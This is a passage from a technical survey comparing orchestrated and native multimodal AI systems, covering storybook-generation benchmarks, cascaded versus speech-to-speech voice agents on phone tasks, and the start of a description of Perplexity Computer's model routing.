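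A missing output doesn't lower this total, because the averages cover only what a system produced. Hyeon and colleagues count omissions separately.

### Which systems did best

The scores here are for each main model's best configuration. The last column gives the number of missing narrations, pictures and speech clips, in that order, out of 900 each.

| Main model | Group | Outside components | Total | Missing |
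|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Orchestrated, large | FLUX.1-Kontext, Parler-large | 7.75 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Orchestrated, large | FLUX.1-Kontext, VoxCPM2 | 7.71 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GLM-4.6V (Z.ai) | Orchestrated, large | FLUX.1-Kontext, VoxCPM2 | 7.65 | 0, 0, 4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (Alibaba) | Partly orchestrated | FLUX.1-Kontext | 7.17 | 11, 11, 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Alibaba) | Orchestrated, small | FLUX.1-Kontext, VoxCPM2 | 7.00 | 0, 0, 6 |
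| Dynin-Omni (Seoul National University) | Native | None | 6.94 | 0, 0, 0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | Orchestrated, small | FLUX.1-Kontext, Parler-large | 6.93 | 0, 0, 0 |
| EMOVA-7B (Huawei and academic partners) | Partly orchestrated | FLUX.1-Kontext | 6.90 | 24, 24, 24 |
| HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni (Naver) | Native | None | 6.20 | 27, 27, 115 |
| Emu3 (Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence) | Partly orchestrated | Parler-large | 5.56 | 50, 50, 50 |
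| Omni-Diffusion (Nanjing University and partners) | Native | None | 5.56 | 0, 16, 85 |
| MMaDA (Princeton University and partners) | Partly orchestrated | Parler-large | 5.37 | 187, 187, 187 |
| AnyGPT (Fudan University) | Native | None | 4.46 | 0, 1, 2 |

All 12 configurations with large backbones beat all 20 others, and this result held when Hyeon and colleagues repeatedly resampled the pages. The order of the top two configurations, which both use Claude and FLUX.1-Kontext, is less certain because they differ by 0.02 points, which is within the sampling error.

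The orchestrated systems with small backbones also did well, winning 59 of the 84 pairwise comparisons between their six configurations and the 14 partly orchestrated and native ones. Only their backbones are small, however. FLUX.1-dev alone has 12 billion parameters, three times as many as the model that writes its prompts.

Two of the four native systems accounted for nearly all of the group's many missing outputs, while Dynin-Omni left out nothing. HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni failed to produce speech on 115 pages, or 13%, and Omni-Diffusion failed to do so on 85. Omni-Diffusion sometimes produced only text when the request explicitly asked for a picture or speech.

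MMaDA, a partly orchestrated system, has the worst record. On 187 pages, or 21%, its plan was unusable because the software couldn't parse it or because it lacked a required field. All three outputs were missing from those pages, although the synthesiser was working. If missing outputs count as zero, MMaDA's best total falls from 5.37 to 4.26, while the average for the large orchestrated systems barely changes. A structured interface therefore works only with a backbone that reliably keeps to the format, but even the 4-billion-parameter backbones did so.

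### Good text, good pictures and good speech

Scores for narration, pictures and speech use different scales, so Hyeon and colleagues ranked the 32 systems separately on each and noted each system's lowest rank. Pictures were the weakest part in 14 systems, and narration and speech in nine each. An even split would be about 11 each, so this count is only modest evidence that pictures are the main difficulty. The size of the shortfall is clearer evidence. The system combining GPT-5.4, FLUX.1-dev and VoxCPM2 outranked at least 30 of the 31 other systems on both narration and speech, but only 18 on pictures. The image judges gave fairly high marks for fitting the general facts about the book and much lower marks for continuing the previous picture.

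Systems with better narration also tended to have better pictures, with a correlation of 0.82, and better speech, with a correlation of 0.88. Pictures and speech had a correlation of 0.69. This could mean that pictures and speech are directly linked, or only that both depend on how well the backbone understands the story. A partial correlation separates the two by removing whatever text quality predicts about each:

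(0.693 − 0.824 × 0.880) / √[(1 − 0.824²)(1 − 0.880²)] ≈ −0.12.

If text were the only link between pictures and speech, their correlation would be about 0.73 (0.824 × 0.880). The actual correlation is slightly lower, and after controlling for text it is −0.12. With 32 systems, that is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it isn't evidence that better pictures lead to worse speech. Text still correlates with pictures at 0.63 after controlling for speech, and with speech at 0.76 after controlling for pictures.

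One would expect this pattern if a single backbone writes the instructions for two components that never communicate, but the way the researchers built the configurations would produce some of it anyway. They attached different image generators to the same backbone and synthesiser. Each swap changes the picture score and leaves the speech score almost unchanged, which weakens the link between the two. Four native models are also too few to show whether pictures and speech are more closely linked when one network produces both.

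### What is lost when a picture becomes a prompt

The best evidence about the text interface comes from comparing the two FLUX generators. Both process a text prompt with encoders of the kind described earlier. FLUX.1-Kontext can also take a picture, and Hyeon and colleagues gave it the current page, so it can copy Fitri's face and the drawing style directly, while FLUX.1-dev has only the backbone's description.

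Ten pairs of configurations differ only in which of these two generators they use. In all ten, the configuration with FLUX.1-Kontext had the higher total, by 0.12 to 0.28 points. With GPT-5.4 and Parler-large, switching to FLUX.1-Kontext raised the judges' score for pictures from 5.8 to 6.5.

Among the five fully orchestrated backbones, adding the reference image raised the picture score least with Claude, from 6.3 to 6.8, and most with InternVL3.5-4B, from 4.9 to 5.8. Claude's prompts already led to better pictures without the image, so a good description can probably recover part of what a text interface loses. It didn't recover everything, since even Claude's pictures improved with the image.

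But the two generators differ in more than their input. Black Forest Labs trained FLUX.1-Kontext to edit pictures, and that training alone may have helped. Running FLUX.1-Kontext without the current page would have separated the effect of the training from that of the input.

A reference picture can also have too much influence. With EMOVA-7B as the main model, switching the image generator to FLUX.1-Kontext raised the CLIP similarity to the real next page from 0.69 to 0.78, the highest of any system using that generator. But the judges scored its pictures lowest among those systems, and the score for the whole page fell from 7.7 to 7.6. Near-copies of the current page would produce this pattern, because neighbouring pages in a book look alike even when the action has moved on.

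One earlier page also doesn't help with a character who isn't on it. *CANVAS* (2026) describes a system that keeps a running record of characters, places and the state of objects across a series of pictures. Native generation doesn't remove the need for something like this. *Preliminary Explorations with GPT-4o(mni) Native Image Generation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o kept characters reasonably consistent when illustrating stories, but that in one story the style changed in the third and fourth pictures.

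### How far the result generalises

The native models are small and open, while the best backbones are large and commercial, so the gap between them reflects size and training budget as well as design. Dynin-Omni has a higher total than five of the six configurations that use 4-billion-parameter backbones.

The groups are not clear-cut. *Dynin-Omni* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) classifies HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni as "compositional" instead of native because that model relies on external image generators such as FLUX. The Dynin-Omni model also contains other developers' work, since Kim and colleagues started from MMaDA and added EMOVA's frozen modules for converting speech into tokens and back. They call the result native because the borrowed modules only convert between formats and one network does the generating. MMaDA failed on 187 pages and its descendant Dynin-Omni on none, which suggests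 that omissions depend more on training than on native design.

All six Omni-StoryBench researchers also worked on Dynin-Omni, a native model. This gave them a reason to favour native models, so their finding that orchestration did better is more credible.

The choice of scores matters more. The four judges' scores account for 86% of the variation in the total. With only the three automatic scores, Dynin-Omni moves from 15th place to first. The automatic scores are higher when a system's page is closer to the real next page, which a system could achieve by copying the current page or by having seen the book in training. The books are public, and Hyeon and colleagues can't rule out that some of the models had seen them.

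When Hyeon and colleagues adjusted the text scores for length, the overall ranking barely changed and the same system came first. Judges that favour long narration would help the orchestrated systems, because their large backbones write narrations averaging more than 200 characters, compared with 143 for Dynin-Omni and 107 in the books. However, AnyGPT got the lowest text score even though its narrations were the longest, at 381 characters.

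In a separate study, 24 human annotators agreed with the judges about the broad order, giving the large orchestrated systems an average of 7.8, the small ones 6.7, the partly orchestrated ones 5.1 and the native ones 4.6. The study covered only ten page turns, and because the annotators used the same criteria as the judges, it can't show whether those criteria are the right ones. The speech scores are the least reliable, because the three speech judges gave the same recordings average scores of 8.3, 5.9 and 4.7. Tests of voice systems on live tasks are a better guide to speech.

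The task may favour systems whose models communicate through text. A vision-language model wrote the description of each next page after seeing the real page, and human reviewers then corrected it. These descriptions and the other annotations make up about 83% of the words in the story material that Hyeon and colleagues checked. Much of what the system has to draw is therefore already described in text. A task that depended on a speaker's tone of voice would probably be harder for these systems, but Omni-StoryBench never gives a system sound as input.

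The material is also limited to English books, and half of the pages have 17 words or fewer. Each test covers a single page turn, so a character who changes gradually over a long book would hardly affect the scores.

### Tests that include large commercial models

In early 2026, the leading commercial models could not have joined the native group because they did not produce all three outputs. In *Modality Maturity Index*, Patel, Hupkes and Strader (2026) gave 893 requests to five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, their employer. Each request called for some combination of text, pictures, audio, video and documents. None of the five models returned audio, and only GPT-5.4 returned any media it had generated itself, all of it pictures.

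In a second experiment, Patel and colleagues gave three models tools for generating pictures, audio and video. The models produced 71% of the requested outputs, compared with about a quarter in the first experiment. The difference doesn't measure the effect of the tools, because two of the three models were different and the researchers designed the run to check their scoring method. Still, a model that can't produce audio needs another component to supply it. The paper dates from May 2026 and does not cover newer designs such as Google's Gemini Omni or Reka's Rho-1.

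Tests limited to text and pictures do include large models that generate images natively, and in those tests the advantage of assembled systems is much less clear. *Wan-Weaver* (2026) reports that Google's Nano Banana had a small overall lead on OpenING, a benchmark of more than 2,000 requests for mixed text and pictures. The other systems included GPT-4o paired with DALL-E 3 and Gemini paired with a FLUX generator. According to the paper, Nano Banana's consistency may come from repeating nearly the same image, the same problem that EMOVA's results suggest.

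*LogiStory* (2026), by contrast, reports that its own assembled system scored higher than Nano Banana on the logic and readability of illustrated stories. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, paired with GPT-4o, did best at keeping characters and style consistent, which the paper attributes to how well GPT-Image-1 edits reference images. This fits the FLUX.1-Kontext result. Access to the earlier picture helps continuity, and an assembled system can have that access too.

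Other comparisons are close. In *GenAgent* (2026), an open system that plans and then calls Alibaba's Qwen-Image scored 0.725 on following instructions, while GPT-4o scored 0.739. In *Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved Text-Image Generation* (2026), a new single model and an assembled system both scored 6.26 on a test of mixed text and pictures, while two older single models scored about 2.8. Each paper presents its own system, so the small differences deserve little weight. *AEGIS* (2026), a benchmark of world knowledge, found that Nano Banana and GPT-Image-1 made better-looking pictures that matched their text better than the open models' did. Native generation can therefore probably do better than the results of the four small models in Omni-StoryBench suggest, at least for pictures.

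None of this settles how well a large native model would do on the full storybook task, including speech. *ViStoryBench* (2026), another benchmark for illustrated stories, leaves out audio to focus on consistency between pictures.

It can also be hard to tell which group a commercial product belongs to. *Uni-MMMU* (2025) lists OpenAI's entry among its "unified" models but describes it as GPT-4.1 calling GPT-Image, which is orchestration. *Trait Collapse in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) notes that GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana rewrite a user's prompt internally before drawing. Because of this rewriting, the researchers tested those two products on only two of the study's four ways of writing prompts. Users can't tell from the picture whether a separate language model does the rewriting.

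## Voice agents built from separate speech and language models

A voice agent, a program that handles phone calls by talking with the caller, has to interpret speech and reply before the silence becomes awkward. The storybook systems only produced speech, and no one was waiting for their output. An integrator can build a voice agent as a cascade of a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser, or use a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in sound and produces sound.

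### One request through three suppliers' models

Suppose a traveller phones an airline, reads out the confirmation code ZKLX8E and asks for a later flight. In one cascade, Deepgram's speech recogniser, Nova-3, transcribes the request. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 receives the transcript, the airline's rules and a list of tools, which are functions in the airline's software that the model can call. It writes a structured message requesting the booking with that code, and the software returns the booking. After more tool calls to search for flights, GPT-5.4 writes a reply, which Cartesia's speech synthesiser, Sonic 3, turns into speech.

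If Nova-3 mistranscribes the caller's booking code as ZKLXAE, GPT-5.4 can't check the recording, because only text passes between the three models. At best, the airline's software reports that no such booking exists, and GPT-5.4 asks the caller to spell the code again.

Besides the models from these three suppliers, the system needs something to decide when the caller has finished speaking. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, tested this cascade using Pipecat, open-source software from the company Daily. Pipecat makes that decision with its own trained model. The agent interrupts the caller if the model decides too early and leaves them waiting in silence if it decides too late.

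With a speech-to-speech model such as OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5, one supplier handles everything from audio input to audio output. The model can in principle use the caller's tone, and it writes text mainly to call tools. However, the integrator can't replace only the speech recognition. In a hybrid design, a language model takes in audio directly and a separate synthesiser speaks its replies.

### How EVA-Bench decides whether a call passes

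Bogavelli and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow compared seven cascades, two hybrids and three speech-to-speech models on 213 scenarios. A customer calls an airline in 50 scenarios, a healthcare worker calls a personnel department in 83, and an employee calls an IT help desk in 80. Each system handled every scenario five times, making 1,065 calls per system.

The caller is simulated by a cascade that uses a synthetic voice from the speech company ElevenLabs. It has a goal and rules for every choice it may face, so each scenario has exactly one correct outcome. Automatic checks flag calls in which the caller made a mistake, such as hanging up too soon. In a review of four of the systems, 12% of calls had to be rerun because of such mistakes.

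A call passes on accuracy only if it meets all three of these conditions:

task completion = 1, faithfulness ≥ 0.5, speech fidelity ≥ 0.95.

Task completion is 1 if the database ends up exactly as it should and 0 otherwise, so one wrong digit or extra change means failure. For faithfulness, a language model judges whether the agent invented facts or broke the company's rules, and a score of 0.5 allows minor lapses. For speech fidelity, a model that takes audio input checks whether the agent pronounced codes, dates and amounts correctly.

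The conditions for passing on experience are

turn-taking ≥ 0.8, conversation progression ≥ 0.5, conciseness ≥ 0.5.

Turn-taking depends on when the agent speaks, so software computes it from the timing of the call. Language models judge the other two measures, which are whether the agent repeats itself or loses track and whether its replies are short enough to follow by ear.

| System | Design | Passed on accuracy | Passed on experience | Average delay |
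|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-3, GPT-5.4, Sonic 3 | Cascade | 50.4% | 0.7% | 3.9 s |
| Scribe, Gemini 3 Flash, Conversational v3 | Cascade | 49.0% | 2.4% | 4.2 s |
| Parakeet, Gemma 4 31B, Kokoro | Cascade | 40.3% | 1.0% | 4.8 s |
| Ink-whisper, Haiku 4.5, Sonic 3 | Cascade | 23.4% | 0.9% | 3.4 s |
| Nova-3, GPT-5.4-mini, Aura-2 | Cascade | 21.0% | 11.3% | 3.1 s |
| Cohere, Gemma 4 26B, Voxtral | Cascade | 20.7% | 20.9% | 2.4 s |
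| Whisper, Qwen3.5-27B, Voxtral | Cascade | 20.5% | 27.3% | 2.3 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | Hybrid | 43.1% | 0.0% | 7.5 s |
| Ultravox | Hybrid | 27.0% | 2.9% | 4.8 s |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Speech-to-speech | 46.7% | 56.6% | 1.8 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Speech-to-speech | 29.2% | 58.9% | 2.3 s |
| GPT-Realtime-mini | Speech-to-speech | 16.3% | 40.6% | 1.5 s |

The difference in accuracy between the GPT-5.4 cascade and GPT-Realtime-1.5 is within the margin of error, but the components of their scores differ. GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed more tasks (74% vs. 61%), while the cascade scored much higher on faithfulness (0.75 vs. 0.36).

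Some of the cascade's lead on faithfulness comes from how Bogavelli and colleagues applied the measure. They judged a cascade's language model against the transcript it received, and a speech-to-speech model against what the caller said. If a recogniser garbles a code and the language model uses it, the language model still counts as faithful, while a speech-to-speech model that makes the same mistake may not.

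GPT-Realtime-1.5 was also somewhat more consistent, with an estimated 28% chance of passing all five attempts at a scenario, compared with 22% for the GPT-5.4 cascade. Bogavelli and colleagues calculated these figures by raising each scenario's pass rate to the fifth power and averaging over scenarios. The cascade's 22% is well above what this formula would give if every scenario were equally hard, so the cascade's failures must cluster in particular scenarios.

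### Why the cascade failed on experience

Most of the gap in experience comes from turn-taking, and most of the turn-taking gap comes from delay. The GPT-5.4 cascade did about as well as GPT-Realtime-1.5 on conciseness and progression, but it scored 0.28 on turn-taking, compared with 0.82 for GPT-Realtime-1.5.

In an ordinary exchange, a reply gets full marks if it starts between 0.5 and 2 seconds after the caller stops. After that the score falls in a straight line and reaches zero at 3.5 seconds, so for a delay of t seconds between those limits it is

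(3.5 − t) / 1.5.

A reply after 2.75 seconds, for example, scores 0.5. When the agent has to call a tool, a reply gets full marks up to 3 seconds and zero from 5 seconds. The GPT-5.4 cascade averaged 5.2 seconds in those turns, so its typical reply scored zero, while GPT-Realtime-1.5 averaged 2.4 seconds. Even these limits are generous, since people in conversation leave about 0.2 seconds between turns, and none of the 12 systems came close to a gap that short.

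The language model accounts for much of the delay. Replacing GPT-5.4 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and Sonic 3 with another synthesiser, reduced the delay on tool-calling turns to 3.6 seconds, but the pass rate for accuracy fell from 50% to 21%. The other cascades show the same trade-off. The three most accurate all took more than 5 seconds on tool-calling turns, and the two fastest passed on accuracy only about a fifth of the time. Using a single supplier does not guarantee speed, since both parts of the slowest system, a hybrid with an average delay of 7.5 seconds, come from Google.

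The GPT-5.4 cascade also stalled, failing to properly finish 36% of its calls, nearly always because the agent went silent. In 68% of these silences, the caller had just said fewer than five words, often a confirmation such as "Yes, that's correct". The other cascade that used the Nova-3 recogniser failed to finish only 11% of its calls, so the recogniser can't be the whole explanation.

A carefully tuned product would probably score higher than 0.7%, because Bogavelli and colleagues kept each system's default settings for detecting the end of a turn and didn't use common methods of reducing delay, such as starting work on a reply before the caller has finished. The choice of 0.8 as the threshold doesn't explain the gap between designs, however, since any threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 separates the same three speech-to-speech models from the other nine systems.

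### One wrong character in a code

Among the seven cascades, those that transcribed names, dates and codes more accurately also completed more tasks (correlation 0.93). With only seven systems, the approximate 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.6 to 0.99, but the result was similar in each of the three groups of scenarios.

Most of these calls begin with the agent checking the caller's identity, and one wrong character blocks everything after that. If a speech recogniser gets each character right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a six-character code right only 83% of the time (0.97⁶). Such an error barely changes the standard measure of a recogniser's quality, the share of words it gets wrong, so an integrator who relies on that measure could easily choose a recogniser that is bad at this job.

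ElevenLabs' recogniser, Scribe, got nearly all the names and codes right, while the other five recognisers got between 59% and 78%. ElevenLabs also made the simulated caller's voice, which may have helped Scribe. The two cascades with Nova-3 transcribed about equally well, but the one with GPT-5.4 completed 61% of its tasks and the one with GPT-5.4-mini completed 47%.

Voice agents can also make mistakes when reading codes aloud. Sonic 3 repeatedly pronounced the airport code LAX as "LEX". GPT-Realtime-1.5 made similar mistakes, and once read only nine digits of a ten-digit number. A caller cannot detect such errors from context.

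### What a transcript leaves out

Apart from speed, the usual argument for speech-to-speech models is that sound carries more than words. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives this a precise form. Let A be the recording, T the recogniser's transcript of it, and Y the answer that the system should give. The acoustic surplus is

I(A;Y) − I(T;Y),

where I(A;Y), the mutual information, measures how much the recording reduces uncertainty about the answer, and I(T;Y) measures the same for the transcript. The surplus can't be negative, because the recogniser derives the transcript from the recording.

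Suppose an agent tells callers that their refund will take five weeks, and some reply "Great, thanks." If half of those callers are sincere and half are sarcastic, the words alone can't distinguish the two groups, so I(T;Y) is 0. If tone always distinguishes them, I(A;Y) is one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The surplus is then one bit, and a cascade loses all of it. If the task is instead to tell whether the caller is talking about a refund or a flight, the surplus is about zero.

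Billa hypothesises that where the surplus is near zero, a speech model and a cascade should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. Earlier comparisons couldn't test this properly because the two systems usually contained different language models, which would give different answers even to the same written text. Billa therefore paired OpenAI's Whisper recogniser with the language model that each speech model was built on: Llama 3.1 for Ultravox, Qwen2 for Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, and Phi-4-mini for Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. These speech models take in sound and reply in text, so the experiment doesn't involve speech synthesis or turn-taking.

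Billa measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of questions on which two systems give the same answer and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Ultravox and its matched cascade scored 0.93 at sorting news stories into four topics. If both used the four topics equally often, that means they agreed on about 95% of stories. They scored 0.78 on common-sense questions and 0.75 at judging whether a film review was positive. On these tasks the words should be enough. Agreement fell to 0.52 for recognising emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends* and 0.55 for detecting sarcasm, where tone should matter.

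On the common-sense questions, Ultravox's agreement with a cascade was only 0.65 when the cascade used a different language model, so part of the apparent effect of processing sound directly was due to the difference in language models.

When Ultravox and its matched cascade both put a news story under the wrong topic, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. They would agree 33% of the time by chance, but that is a weak baseline because any two systems are likely to make some of the same mistakes, such as filing a story about a software company under business instead of technology. More tellingly, the transcript was correct in 81% of these shared errors, so those mistakes came from the language model that both systems share.

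Not every speech model behaved like a cascade. Qwen2-Audio's agreement with its matched cascade ranged from 0.54 to 0.85 on tasks where the words should be enough, but was only 0.05, close to chance, on sarcasm. This difference didn't help Qwen2-Audio, which detected sarcasm only 53% of the time, where guessing gives about 50%. The result shows that two systems can disagree even when the audio adds little useful information beyond the words, although the speech model then has one less reason to do better than the cascade.

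### Speech models that make little use of tone

Most of the speech models had no advantage on tasks where tone should have helped them. Billa's strongest cascade, which joined Whisper to a newer Qwen model, recognised 52% of the emotions from text alone, compared with 30% to 44% for the three open speech models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash equalled the cascade on emotion and beat it on sarcasm, 68% to 60%. Nobody outside Google could match Gemini's language model, so its lead on sarcasm may come from better reasoning about the words.

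Billa also found that the loudness of the speech, and to a lesser extent its pitch, could still be recovered from Ultravox's internal numbers at the last layer. But the model hardly used this information. When Billa removed the parts of those numbers that carry pitch and loudness, Ultravox's score on emotions fell by only 3 points.

Removing the parts that predict text lowered the model's accuracy on news topics from 83% to 0%, while removing an equally large random part lowered it only to 79%. Billa concludes that the model depends on an internal transcript. But a model that had lost only the transcript could still guess one topic in four correctly, so the 0% suggests that the removal had a further effect. Billa also applied the removal while the model was writing its answer, which may have damaged its ability to write.

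In a different test that is easier to interpret, Billa converted the numbers in Ultravox's last layer into words and gave them to a separate copy of Llama 3.1. The words were a rough paraphrase at best, but Llama sorted the news stories as accurately as Ultravox did, with an agreement of 0.94. Llama did little better than guessing on film reviews, since losing a single "not" can reverse a review's meaning.

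Developers can train a model to use tone without building it from scratch. In *AzeroS*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) joined a frozen language model to two frozen speech encoders, one for words and one for emotion and the speaker's voice. They trained only the two connectors, which have 24 million parameters each. For the second connector, they gave the language model transcripts with written labels such as "Emotion: Happy" and recorded its replies. They then trained the connector so that the language model would give the same replies from sound. Like other trained connectors, these only work with models whose weights can be downloaded.

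### Two tests that disagree about noise

Billa found that noise lowered the scores of cascades less than those of speech models. With background chatter as loud as the speaker, the strongest cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points on tasks where the words should be enough, while the speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of those tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 2 points ahead of the cascade at judging film reviews to almost 6 points behind.

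In EVA-Bench, by contrast, an accent and background noise together reduced task completion more for cascades than for speech-to-speech models. Bogavelli and colleagues repeated 90 of their scenarios with a French-accented caller, with coffee-shop noise, and with both. With both, the cascades completed 19 percentage points fewer tasks on average, and the speech-to-speech models about 5 points fewer. The drops varied widely between systems.

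| System in EVA-Bench | Accent | Noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade with Nova-3 and GPT-5.4 | −14.4 | −19.9 | −31.4 |
| Cascade with Whisper | −12.8 | −19.5 | −22.8 |
| Cascade with Parakeet | −3.3 | −5.9 | −6.2 |
| Cascade with Scribe | −0.1 | −1.6 | −4.5 |
| Ultravox (hybrid) | −1.9 | −0.4 | −9.0 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | +4.1 | −5.5 | −9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | −0.7 | −3.3 | −2.2 |

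These are changes in task completion, in percentage points. The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Billa | Bogavelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2026 | May 2026 |
| Task | Answer a question about one recording | Complete a whole phone call using tools |
| What the system needs from the speech | Mostly the gist | Exact names and codes |
| Noise | Several people talking, up to as loud as the speaker | A coffee shop, much quieter than the speaker by default |
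| Accent | Not varied | One French-accented voice for each gender |
| Recognisers | Whisper | Whisper and five others |
| Speech models | Three small open models and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Two from OpenAI and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live |

The accent explains only part of the disagreement, because the cascades in EVA-Bench lost about 10 points on average from noise alone. The loudness of the noise can't explain any of it. EVA-Bench's default signal-to-noise ratio is 15 decibels, so the speech has about 32 times the power of the noise. In Billa's harshest test, the speech and noise had equal power, which should have hurt the cascades more.

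The choice of recogniser doesn't explain the difference either, since both experiments include the same version of Whisper. With that version, Billa's strongest cascade lost at most 4.2 points in very loud noise, while the Whisper cascade in EVA-Bench lost 19.5 in much milder noise. The most likely cause is therefore the task. A story about football is still recognisably about football when a few words are wrong, but a confirmation code is wrong if a single character is. Billa's cascade sorted news stories equally well even with a much smaller version of Whisper.

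The acoustic surplus describes the same difference. T is the transcript the recogniser produced, including any errors. When noise makes the recogniser write the wrong code, the recording contains information the transcript lacks, so the surplus grows even though tone is irrelevant. A speech model can then do better than a cascade if it recovers the code from the sound.

On phone calls, noise can also confuse the software that decides when a caller has finished speaking, a problem that doesn't arise with Billa's single recordings. In EVA-Bench, the Whisper cascade's turn-taking score fell further under noise than any other system's, so it may have failed some tasks because of turn-taking errors even though Whisper transcribed the words correctly.

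The two experiments also used different speech models. Billa tested an old version of Gemini and models with 5.6 to 8.4 billion parameters, while the speech-to-speech models in EVA-Bench were recent commercial products. Ultravox appears in both experiments, and noise alone hardly affected it in EVA-Bench. But the versions may differ, so this doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the task.

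In EVA-Bench, the cascades with Scribe and Parakeet lost less than GPT-Realtime-1.5 did when the accent and noise were combined, so the benchmark doesn't show that cascades are fragile as a class. Scribe may have benefited from the ElevenLabs voice, but Parakeet comes from Nvidia and had no such advantage. For an integrator concerned about noise, the choice of recogniser seems to matter more than the choice between a cascade and a speech-to-speech model. A firmer answer would require testing Billa's matched pairs on noisy calls full of codes.

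### Scores by voice and by text

Speech-to-speech models also have trouble with accents and codes. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) took 278 customer-service tasks from an existing text benchmark and had a simulated caller present them by voice. They tested speech-to-speech models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, but no cascades.

| Model | Text | Voice, clean | Voice, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
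| GPT-5, which reasons before replying | 85% | | |
| GPT-4.1, which does not | 54% | | |
| xAI's Grok Voice Agent | | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 | | 49% | 35% |
| Google's Gemini Live 2.5 Flash | | 31% | 26% |

Much of the gap between 85% and 51% may come from the need to reply quickly rather than from the use of speech. GPT-5 could take as long as it needed, and GPT-4.1, which answers without reasoning first, did barely better in text than the best voice agent did with clean sound. A cascade could use a reasoning model such as GPT-5 as its language model, but the caller would then have to wait. The cascades in EVA-Bench face the same trade-off between accuracy and delay.

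The realistic calls combined noise, varied accents, interruptions and sounds not meant for the agent. Ray and colleagues also tested these separately on the retail tasks. Accents lowered scores by 10 points on average, interruptions and other turn-taking difficulties by 7, and noise by 4. The drop from accents ranged from 1 point for Google's model to 18 for xAI's. GPT-Realtime-1.5 dropped 11 points, although the French accent in EVA-Bench had not measurably affected it. EVA-Bench's finding that speech-to-speech models handle accents well may therefore depend on its use of a single accent.

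Ray and colleagues examined 91 failed calls and attributed 77 of the failures to the agent. The first serious error was in recognising speech in 26 of those 77 calls and in reasoning in 29. The agents often got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them out, so putting everything into one model doesn't remove the problem that limits cascades.

The agents also had trouble telling when to reply. GPT-Realtime-1.5 responded whenever it should have, but it ignored only 6% of the coughs, murmurs of "mm-hmm" and remarks to other people. The simulated caller in EVA-Bench rarely tests this, so the model's experience score of 57% comes from unusually orderly calls.

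### Newer results

More recent speech-to-speech models still fail more than half of such tasks. *DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia et al., August 2026) tested five of them on 144 scenarios in banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, logistics and giving directions to a pedestrian. xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 did best with 49%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 with 43%. One system's score ranged from 20% to 67% depending on the setting. The tasks differ from the earlier ones, so comparing the scores doesn't measure progress. The paper also tested no cascades, so its results don't show whether the newer models now outperform them.

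*Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (Koudounas, Futami and colleagues, June 2026) compared many cascades of recognisers, translation models and synthesisers with single models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni. Neither design was best on every measure. The best and worst systems differed by only a few points in translation quality, but by more than 30% in how natural the speech sounded and how well it kept the original speaker's voice.

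A transcript leaves out the speaker's voice and other acoustic information. A cascade can still preserve the voice if the integrator gives the synthesiser a sample of the original speech, much as FLUX.1-Kontext received the previous page of the storybook along with the prompt.

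## Perplexity Computer, a product that calls models from several labs

Perplexity Computer decides which models to use for each request, whereas a voice agent sends every call through the same models in the same order. Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, launched the product on 25 February 2026 for subscribers who pay $200 a month. A user describes a result, such as a report or a working app, and the system produces it in the background over hours or even months.

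At launch, Computer could call 19 models, six of which VentureBeat named. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the orchestrator and also wrote code. Google supplied Gemini for research, Nano Banana for images and Veo 3.1 for video. xAI's Grok did small jobs where speed mattered, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 handled broad web searches and recall from very long texts. Perplexity also uses Chinese models with downloadable weights. It retrains them, partly to remove what its executives called "state-infused propaganda", and runs them in its own American data centres.

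Perplexity Computer had three orchestrators in its first 68 days, according to *Perplexity Computer, Going Into 2027* (Karo, 2026), a review written after nine months of near-daily use. The third, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, replaced Claude Opus 4.7 on 4 May. Bonifacic (2026), in *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI*, names Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as cloud models in September.

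Perplexity's introduction to the product, *What is Computer?*, lists assistants for market research, financial analysis and news monitoring, and others that coordinate them, but names none of the models behind them. The company did announce the May switch in its changelog, according to *Perplexity Computer in May 2026* (2026).

### From a request to a finished handout

HuggingGPT, a 2023 research system in which ChatGPT called models from a public website, is the published precursor to this design. It planned the tasks, selected a model for each, ran the models, and then wrote a response from their results. ETV Bharat's *Perplexity Computer Explained* (2026) describes much the same sequence in Computer.

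Suppose a teacher asks for a one-page handout on how a canal lock lifts a boat, with a picture and a ten-second video. The orchestrator first splits the request into tasks and works out which depend on others. With the models available at launch, the plan might look like this.

| Task | Waits for | Input | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find out how a lock works | Nothing | The teacher's request | Gemini |
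| 2. Write the text | Task 1 | Research notes | Gemini |
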